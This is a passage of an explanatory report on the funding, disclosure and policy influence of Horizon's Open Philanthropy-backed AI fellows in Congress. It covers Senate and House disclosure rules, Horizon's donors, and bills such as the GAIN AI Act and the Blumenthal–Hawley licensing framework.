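The same gap affects other programmes. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* gives the example of the Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies, which sent four fellows to Congress in 2017 and 2018. Its sponsors included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. The fellows' forms correctly named the institute that sent them, so a reader would not have learned that an oil lobby helped fund the programme.

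The forms are public, but when POGO investigated, the Senate kept them on paper in an office in Washington. AAAS's alumni directory listed 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, and POGO found both required forms for only 30%. About 14% of the reports senators filed between April 2016 and July 2018 left out who was paying. According to Stretton's *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, one senator's office filed 82 reports from 1997 to 2000 and then none until after 2011, although an alumni list shows a fellow there in 2009.

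Even so, the forms can be useful. Without one, POGO could not have questioned the funding of Benjamin Reinke, a fellow whom Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked in April 2016 for his work on an energy bill. His form showed that the American Nuclear Society was paying him $60,000, and POGO found that the society had lobbied for nuclear provisions that became part of the bill. The society replied that it kept an arm's-length relationship with its fellows and obeyed the ethics rules.

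An ordinary Horizon fellow earns too little to have to disclose personal finances, including any shares in an AI company, to the Senate, but a senior fellow would have to. Unlike senior Senate staff, however, fellows who earn enough to file these disclosures don't have to report share trades promptly, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021).

The House asks for much less. It collects no form about outside-paid fellows and keeps no list of them. For its mandatory ethics training, the House Ethics Committee (2025) counts only people the House pays as employees, including fellows, which leaves out a fellow on Horizon's payroll. Yet anyone who wants to take a privately sponsored trip must send the committee a request at least 30 days before leaving, so a House office faces more paperwork for a weekend trip funded by a foundation than for a foundation-funded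 adviser who stays a year.

Witnesses at hearings must disclose government contracts and payments from foreign governments, as POGO's *Congress: Amend House Rules on Congressional Fellows* (2016) explains. The House has since added a question about whether a witness is a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the hearing. Neither rule covers gifts from a private American foundation. A RAND witness could have to list federal contracts, RAND's main source of income, but not Open Philanthropy's gifts for work on the subject of the hearing.

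### What the institutions published by choice

Think tanks don't have to name their donors, but many do, including CSET and RAND. The Center for a New American Security told Politico only that it takes money from a broad range of sources for purposes that fit its mission.

Open Philanthropy discloses more than most foundations are required to. It publishes descriptions of its grants, and its page on the first fellowship cohort names the hosts. But it typically does not publish contractor agreements, and Zwetsloot ran the first fellowship as a consultant, so some payments for that work may not appear on the website.

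Horizon publishes its fellows' names, backgrounds and hosts, which suggests it was not trying to hide them. Politico used that information to identify the fellow who had come to Senator Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon also states that it takes no corporate or government money. This policy rules out a donation from OpenAI, but it would not stop an OpenAI employee from giving through a donor-advised fund.

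### How much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy?

In October 2023 Politico asked Zwetsloot what portion of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, and he did not answer. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, would not say how much it had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant of nearly $3 million. He called the number "in flux" because it depended on how many fellows and hosts chose to extend for another year.

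The table gives the best answer available from the filings. It leaves out the Silicon Valley grant, whose date and amount don't fit, though that grant could account for much of the 2023 money with no named source. The 2024 total is Horizon's revenue minus its investment income.

| Year | Donations to Horizon | From Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund | From other named donors | Through donor-advised fund sponsors | No named source | Possible share from Open Philanthropy and its main donors |
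|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.94 million | $11.94 million | None | None | None | 100% |
| 2023 | $3.93 million | None listed | $0.14 million | $5,000 | $3.79 million | 0% to 97% |
| 2024 | $12.56 million | None listed | $0.32 million | $11.23 million | $1.01 million | 0% to 97% |
| All three years | $28.43 million | $11.94 million | $0.45 million | $11.23 million | $4.81 million | 42% to 98% |

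Zwetsloot could have given Politico a fairly precise answer. Horizon had raised $15.9 million from its founding to the end of 2023, at least 75% of it from Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. If "current funding" meant only new donations in 2023, the share could have been much lower, perhaps zero. But Horizon had begun the year with $11.7 million in the bank, all of it from those two donors, and spent only $4.2 million that year.

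Levine's answer was literally defensible, because he was talking about spending on fellows, and a general support grant can pay for other things. It was still misleading, because Good Ventures had already given Horizon $11.8 million, and that number was not in flux. Politico's readers learned of one grant of nearly $3 million, about a fifth of the $14.8 million that Open Philanthropy and its main donors had by then provided for the fellowship and Horizon.

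Horizon filed its 2022 return in September 2023, a month before Politico's article. A reader who obtained the return and knew the 2% rule could have worked out that one donor had supplied nearly all the funding. The donor's name surfaced later, when Cause IQ added the Good Ventures grant to its database on 10 August 2024, ten months after Politico had asked.

The 2024 record is less informative because about 89% of that year's donations came through three sponsors of donor-advised funds. The largest, National Philanthropic Trust, gave $7.5 million. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's name since November 2025) has used the same sponsor for a gift to RAND. If Coefficient also recommended all of this grant, it would have provided about 60% of Horizon's donations in 2024 and 68% over the three years. But the trust manages money for many donors. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to the entrepreneurs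 it advises, and they may also give through donor-advised funds. Horizon told the Examiner in 2025 that it has "many donors", which could be true even if one of them provides most of the money. Horizon could resolve the question by publishing Coefficient's share of its donations.

### Did Horizon mask its funder?

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado, was the longtime board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, which reviews allegations against House members. He told Politico that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or leading AI companies. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", and compared the arrangement to a hypothetical case in which AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby group, used an "ostensibly arm's-length foundation" to pay for foreign policy experts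 in congressional offices.

Levine replied that Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy only until they could set up their own legal entity and pay fellows directly. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon now operated independently and did not direct fellows to particular offices.

The programme's history supports Levine's account of the motive. The programme carried Open Philanthropy's name in its first year, which would be odd if the aim was to hide the funder, and Open Philanthropy published the grant that paid for it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy named Open Philanthropy as Horizon's initial funder when Horizon was a year old. A new nonprofit also has ordinary reasons to separate from its funder, such as hiring its own staff and attracting other donors.

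But Skaggs was also talking about what Congress and the public can see, and there he has a stronger case. Once Horizon paid the fellows, a correctly completed Senate form would no longer mention Open Philanthropy. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian worried that lawmakers would adopt its policies without knowing about the conflicts of interest behind them. An aide who sat next to a Horizon fellow could have found the connection with an internet search, but would first have had to suspect one. When a reporter asked how large the connection was, neither organisation gave a figure.

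The AIPAC comparison is fair about disclosure. Most people in Washington would want to know if a group with strong views on Israel were paying a senator's Middle East adviser, however expert and honest the adviser was, and Open Philanthropy has strong views on AI. The comparison is less fair about control, because AIPAC lobbies for particular bills while Horizon takes no policy positions, and nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy directed Horizon's fellows after the split. The part of the charge about AI companies is weaker still, because no AI company is known to have funded Horizon.

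None of this is evidence that Horizon or Open Philanthropy broke a disclosure rule. Horizon could legally withhold its donors' names, its donors could legally use donor-advised funds, and neither organisation had to answer Politico. Whether fellows stayed within the ethics limits on their work is a separate question. The only disclosure duty that may have been neglected was the senators' duty to file the forms. POGO's counts, which predate Horizon, show that senators often failed to file them, and nobody appears to have published a check of the forms for Horizon's fellows. On the available evidence, Horizon and Open Philanthropy complied with weak rules and, when asked about the money, disclosed little more than the rules required.

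### What would better rules cost?

The easiest reform would be for the House to adopt the Senate's form, which has a single page of questions, and for both chambers to post completed forms online. In 2016, POGO and five other groups, including the National Taxpayers Union and the Rutherford Institute, asked the House to require fellows to disclose who pays them and how much. When POGO ran its own congressional fellowship in 2018 and 2019, it published a similar report for each fellow, and Stretton told Congress that this had not been an undue burden. The main drawback would be less privacy for fellows, since anyone could look up their pay. Congress would also have to enforce the rule, and the Senate has often failed to enforce its own.

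This reform would still give the public only the name "Horizon". Congress could go further by requiring offices to name the ultimate funder in staff directories and on the forms. A programme with hundreds of donors can't list them all beside each fellow's name, so the rule would need a threshold. If it covered anyone who had given at least 10% of a programme's donations over three years, Horizon would have had to name Good Ventures for 2022 to 2024. It would also have had to find out who was behind the money from National Philanthropic Trust (26%) and Vanguard Charitable (12%), or stop accepting grants of that size from unnamed donors. Some donors would probably stop giving. They may have respectable reasons for anonymity, such as avoiding harassment or a flood of requests. The programme would lose their money even if they had no interest in AI policy.

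Recusal by topic would deal with the conflict itself. POGO's fellows agreed not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and some had to sell assets or withdraw from particular work. POGO also limited its conversations with them to matters such as pay and administration. For Horizon, a broad version of this rule would defeat the purpose of the fellowship. Stretton anticipated the objection that expert fellows would be useless if they couldn't work in their own field. He answered that the programmes exist to educate fellows and "not to provide free labor for congressional offices". His answer is faithful to the rules, but following it would leave the offices about as short of expertise as before.

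A narrower rule could bar fellows only from working on bills that their programme's main funder has publicly supported or opposed. Fellows could then explain how AI models work and help with most legislation. But the rule would give funders a reason to keep their opinions private, and somebody would have to track the opinions they did publish. Stretton has also proposed that former fellows wait a year before lobbying the office where they worked. This would do little harm, since it would not affect those who stay in government or go into research.

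Congress could also pay for the fellows itself, which would remove the outside funder. At Horizon's 2026 rate of about $134,000 each, one technical fellow for every voting member of Congress would cost about $72 million a year. A programme for only the committees that write AI bills would cost far less. But Congress would have to compete with AI companies for the same people, and the members who control the budget would decide which offices got help. Stretton and Zwetsloot, who disagree about whether Horizon's fellows should work on AI bills, both want Congress to have enough expert staff of its own.

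## Is there evidence that the money changed policy?

There is good evidence that people from these institutions took part in making policy, but much less that policy would have been different without them. Participation counts as influence only if a text, vote or rule would have come out differently without the grantee. If a fellow writes a clause that the senator had already decided on and that a committee lawyer would otherwise have written the following week, the fellow's work has not changed the law.

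A fellowship's effect on policy also depends on whether the office would have had a similar specialist without it. Akin's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) reports that AAAS had AI fellows in six Senate offices in September 2023. Two of those senators, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, also had AI fellows from Horizon. Both would still have had a specialist to ask if Horizon had never existed.

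### From matching words to an empty desk

The table ranks the public evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of evidence | Best example | Why it falls short of proof |
|---|---|---|
| A policy repeats distinctive words or numbers from a grantee's text | Jeff Alstott's testimony and the 2023 executive order share a threshold of 10²⁶ operations | RAND was already helping the White House, so the number could have travelled in either direction |
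| An official who made the decision describes the grantee's part in it | Ben Buchanan's account of the 2022 chip controls | Buchanan came from CSET and is proud of the policy |
| The grantee takes credit | Jason Matheny told RAND's staff in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls" | "Informed" can mean almost anything, and a chief executive has reason to praise the staff's work |
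| A policy resembles a grantee's recommendation | Licensing for advanced AI, which Matheny and Alstott both favoured | Other people recommended it too |
| A fellow works in the sponsor's office | Horizon fellows worked for Senators Jim Banks and Richard Blumenthal | It shows an opportunity and nothing more |

The better evidence all concerns RAND and CSET. That may be because they had more influence than the fellows, but they also leave more of a record. Think tanks publish reports under their own names, while fellows write memos that stay in the office and drafts that go out under a senator's name. Open Philanthropy expected fellows to do such work. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* quoted a page on Open Philanthropy's website that said fellows would be "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues".

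Counting AI bills from offices with fellows would be a misleading way to measure the fellows' influence, because members who already plan to legislate on AI have the most reason to want a fellow. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced his bill on reporting AI incidents in June 2026, about four months before news emerged that he was recruiting an AI fellow. If the fellow had arrived first, the bill would look like the fellow's work.

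Horizon may have the data for a fairer test. It says most fellows receive several offers, so for many placements another office must have wanted the same fellow and not got one. Someone could compare what the offices that got a fellow did on AI over the next two years with what the others did. This would be far better evidence than anyone has now, but it would still be imperfect. Fellows choose the offices they find most promising, and 15 congressional placements are too few to reveal anything but a large effect.

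### The GAIN AI Act

Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act in August 2025. It would have given American customers a right of first refusal on advanced AI chips. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, a chipmaker seeking a licence to sell to China or certain other countries would first have had to offer the chips to American buyers and show that it was not giving the foreign customer a better price. If Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese company and American firms offered to take 7,000, at most 3,000 could go to China. The bill would work much like a ban during a severe shortage and do very little during a glut.

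Nothing public shows what the Horizon fellow in Banks's office did. The bill is a natural example for critics to cite because many effective altruists support export controls, Banks had hosted the fellow, and his office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. According to the newspaper, the fellow was there before the bill, when the office was writing letters about Nvidia with Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff. It does not say whether the fellow was still there when Banks's staff drafted the bill.

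Many other people wanted the GAIN AI Act. Banks was already one of the leading critics of China in Congress, and President Trump had just given him a new reason to act by reversing a plan to block exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. Banks introduced a stand-alone version of the bill in November, and *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025) lists original cosponsors ranging from Warren and Chuck Schumer on the left to Tom Cotton on the right. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy enormous numbers of chips, also stood to gain. Microsoft supported the bill publicly and Amazon did so privately, according to BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*. Anthropic backed it too, but Moskovitz and Tuna had given away their Anthropic shares by then, so they no longer stood to profit personally.

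Nvidia instead blamed the proposal on AI "doomers", and it could have made as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year, according to *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*. Banks called his proposal an "America First amendment". Nvidia was right that people worried about AI safety had joined the campaign. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund defended the bill to Transformer, and Open Philanthropy had given the fund's sister charity, the Center for AI Safety, $5.2 million in late 2022. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in its *Letter to Congress* (2025) that the bill would keep American innovators "at the front of the line" while chips were scarce. If the donors' money helped the bill, it may have been through advocacy groups, which work in the open, rather than through one fellow.

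Brookings and CSIS both hosted fellows from Horizon's first cohort, and both published arguments against the GAIN AI Act. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* objected that the bill would restrict even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* recommended attracting engineers and building clean power for data centres instead. Yet Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, told Transformer that every chip Nvidia sold to China would have come at the expense of a customer elsewhere.

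Horizon was not the only programme that supplied technical help. TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* describes a fellow working on semiconductors and export controls for the majority staff of the House select committee on China. That does not show that Banks's office could have had such a fellow.

The bill never became law, so it changed no rule on chip exports, whatever the Horizon fellow contributed to it. Banks tried to attach it to the defence bill, which carries a good deal of unrelated legislation because Congress passes it every year. The House passed its version of the defence bill without Banks's measure on 10 September 2025, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). Later that month David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the measure, but the Senate passed it on 9 October. Bloomberg Government's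 *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) called this a setback for the chip industry. About two months later, negotiators left the measure out of the final defence bill after Nvidia and the White House had lobbied against it, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

Banks then proposed a stricter bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would bar sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It was in the Senate's defence bill by July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). In November the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said a consensus for limits was growing, after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for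 China (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval the bill needed to join the final defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not yet voted on that package.

Nobody has shown that the fellow shaped the 2025 bill or that the later bill depended on it. Both would have to be true for the fellow to deserve some credit for the later bill. A spy scandal is a more obvious reason for the House leadership to change its mind.

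### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for an AI law that would require companies to get a licence from an independent oversight body if they build sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. The outline also covered companies' legal liability for harm, export controls, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

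Blumenthal's Horizon fellow had come directly from OpenAI, whose chief executive wanted licensing. When Politico asked whether the fellow was helping to develop the licensing plan, Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say, replying instead that the senator makes "his own, independent decisions on policy". The fellow could still have drafted the entire plan, because a senator can decide for himself what to propose and leave the drafting to someone else.

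The timing suggests that Blumenthal didn't need a fellow to hear of licensing. He chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's panel on technology, and Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to it on 16 May 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Altman recommended licensing to Blumenthal and Hawley in person. Blumenthal's office did not host anyone from Horizon's 2022 cohort, so his fellow probably joined later and may have worked there only briefly before September.

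Blumenthal also had his own reasons to support licensing. Opening another hearing in July, he said that Congress must not repeat its mistakes on social media, "which was to delay and disregard the danger", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, and a biography published by the law firm Mayer Brown describes him fighting for people against "large and powerful special interests". A politician with that record might well be drawn to licensing regardless of who worked in his office.

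RAND is more likely than Horizon to have influenced the framework. Alstott had sent his own licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staffers by 19 April, almost a month before Altman, the best-known advocate of licensing, testified. If Blumenthal's or Hawley's staff were among them, they had a detailed plan from an Open Philanthropy grantee before Altman made his case to them. But the recipients' names are not public, and outsiders can't compare the proposal's wording with the framework's because the proposal is unpublished too. Publishing it would be the simplest way to test whether it influenced the framework. Alstott's Senate testimony can't be used instead, because he gave it on 19 September, after the framework had come out.

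Congress has not enacted licensing. The senators returned to the subject in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a testing programme at the Energy Department. Alstott had mentioned that department two years earlier as a possible place for such powers. It would be a fairly obvious place to test dangerous technology even if he had not, because it runs the national laboratories that look after America's nuclear weapons.

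### What the host offices would say

Reporters asked seven congressional offices about their Horizon fellows, and four gave some account of the work. Heinrich's office and the House Science Committee said their own staff supervised or directed the fellow, and Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its AI fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes several provisions on AI research. The aide said the committee had since hired the fellow full-time.

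Blumenthal's office answered without addressing the question. Rounds's office did not respond to Politico, and Banks's did not respond to the Examiner. So neither of the offices whose bills are at issue has publicly described the fellow's work.

An office's silence is weak evidence of outside influence, since offices rarely discuss who drafted what, and an honest answer could raise the unsettled question of whether Senate guidance lets these fellows work on AI bills. The denials are not much stronger evidence against it, since politicians rarely admit to being influenced.

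The Commerce Committee's answer is the most informative of the seven. The aide volunteered that a fellow had worked on the implementation or content of policy under a major law and then joined the staff, which is what Horizon hopes will happen in a placement. But the answer doesn't show what the committee would have done with someone else in the job.

### What research says about staff and advice

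Political scientists have found that staff matter, though they have not studied AI fellows. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked about 100 senior congressional staffers to estimate what their constituents thought about several policies, then compared the answers with estimates from large opinion polls. The staffers were often badly wrong. Those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information were further off, and staffers tended to assume that constituents shared their own opinions.

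This supports the critics' general point that the people who brief an office can affect how its staff see the world. But few of the staffers invited to take part did so, and those who listen to business groups may already have been conservative. Knowing what voters want also differs from knowing how a chip works. The study can't show whether Horizon's fellows improve an office's judgement by correcting technical mistakes or worsen it by exaggerating risks.

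Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan's *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the US House of Representatives* (2017) came closer to measuring an effect on votes. They traced important staffers who moved from one House member's office to another's. Members linked by such a move voted more alike, and were more alike in how effectively they passed legislation, than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Staffers may carry ideas and contacts with them, but a staffer looking for a new job will also often pick a member who resembles the old one. The researchers adjusted for similarities they could measure, but no adjustment can fully remove the effect of that choice.

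These studies cover senior or important staff, who have more authority than a fellow on a one-year placement, so a fellow probably has less influence on most subjects. AI could be an exception, because Irwin found no House member with a staffer who works only on AI, and the only specialist in a room may have more influence than their rank suggests.

Evaluations of science fellowships tend to ask alumni about their careers and whether they found the year worthwhile. No published evaluation seems to have compared the laws or votes of offices that had fellows with those of similar offices that did not. Horizon's retention figures likewise show where alumni work, but not whether they changed policy.

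### Does catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

Critics also claim that the network draws legislators' attention to the wrong problems. Deborah Raji told Politico that its preoccupation with speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing" and would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would devote its one serious attempt at AI legislation to the wrong problem. RAND replied that analysts can study both speculative and present dangers, but this does not address the concern about legislators' time.

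The best experimental evidence on the subject concerns the public. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate social harm, or a benefit, and then said how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more in any case.

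This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about Congress, because committees have limited time for hearings and must choose between topics. The participants also read only a few headlines, whereas a fellow advises a senator for a year.

Congress's activity in 2023 fits the crowding-out claim poorly. By 25 July the Senate Judiciary Committee had held five hearings on AI that year, two of them in Blumenthal's panel, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). The other three were about patents, copyright and human rights. That autumn Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young held nine closed forums on AI for senators. Three of the four had Horizon fellows, and photographs show at least two of the fellows at the September forum. Only one forum was chiefly about doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with jobs, elections,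 privacy and copyright. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework paired licensing with protections for consumers and children.

The most prominent number in the plan the four senators published in May 2024 was the $32 billion a year, at minimum, that it called for in AI research and development outside defence. If anything displaced rules on present harms from the plan, it was more likely enthusiasm for innovation than fear of extinction. The network may still have had a smaller effect. Without it, perhaps none of the nine forums would have been about doomsday and one more would have been about bias.

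Laws are a harder test of influence than hearings. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them. Congress therefore acted on a clearly present harm, while it did not pass licensing. But the act is an exception. Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most of Congress's successful AI legislation since late 2022 has been in the annual defence bill. Chips and cyberattacks fit more easily into that bill than biased hiring software does, so security would have had an advantage over civil rights even without philanthropically funded fellows.

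The claim has looked stronger since then. According to *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, catastrophic risk was one of the few subjects of AI governance legislation to gain momentum in 2026. Raji could fairly say she predicted this, but events explain much of it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. For months before that, Trump administration officials had dismissed such dangers. Years of funded research may have better prepared some officials to understand the news, but no one has measured that effect.

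The Great American AI Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, shows how crowding out could result from a bargain over legislation rather than a shortage of attention. Bullock calls it the best federal safety framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good because it would broadly override state AI laws. States have passed many of the country's rules on present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes. If the final text overrode those too, people would lose existing protections in exchange for a federal law about catastrophes.
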